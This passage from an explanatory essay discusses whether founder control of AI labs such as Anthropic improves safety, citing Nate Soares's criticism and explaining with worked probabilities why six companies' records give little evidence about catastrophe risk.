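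Nate Soares, another signatory, is unsure whether the defence that others would build AI less safely makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason, including Anthropic, must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He accuses Amodei of avoiding a television interviewer's direct question about whether AI could kill everyone.

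The founders' new majority protects them from investors who want less caution, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint that the founders themselves accept too much risk.

### How little six companies can prove

If founder control had no effect on safety, any given pair of the six companies in the table would still have a 1 in 15 chance of taking the top two places. That chance is low, but too high for the ranking to settle the question. The companies also differ in many ways besides control. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who worried about advanced AI, while Meta and Google began with other businesses, and DeepSeek works under a different government.

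These companies' records can hardly measure the risk of a catastrophe, the outcome people worry about most. Suppose each founder-controlled lab had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of the other labs had a 1% chance. Four founder-controlled labs would still have an 85% chance of getting through two years without a catastrophe, compared with 92% for four of the others. Two quiet years would therefore provide almost no evidence about which group was safer.

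Anthropic now offers a slightly better comparison, because the same founders have led it without a voting majority and will lead it with one. If it later withholds a profitable model despite investors' objections, the founders' majority may be part of the reason. But its competitors, its models and the laws it must follow will have changed too, and those changes could also explain the decision.
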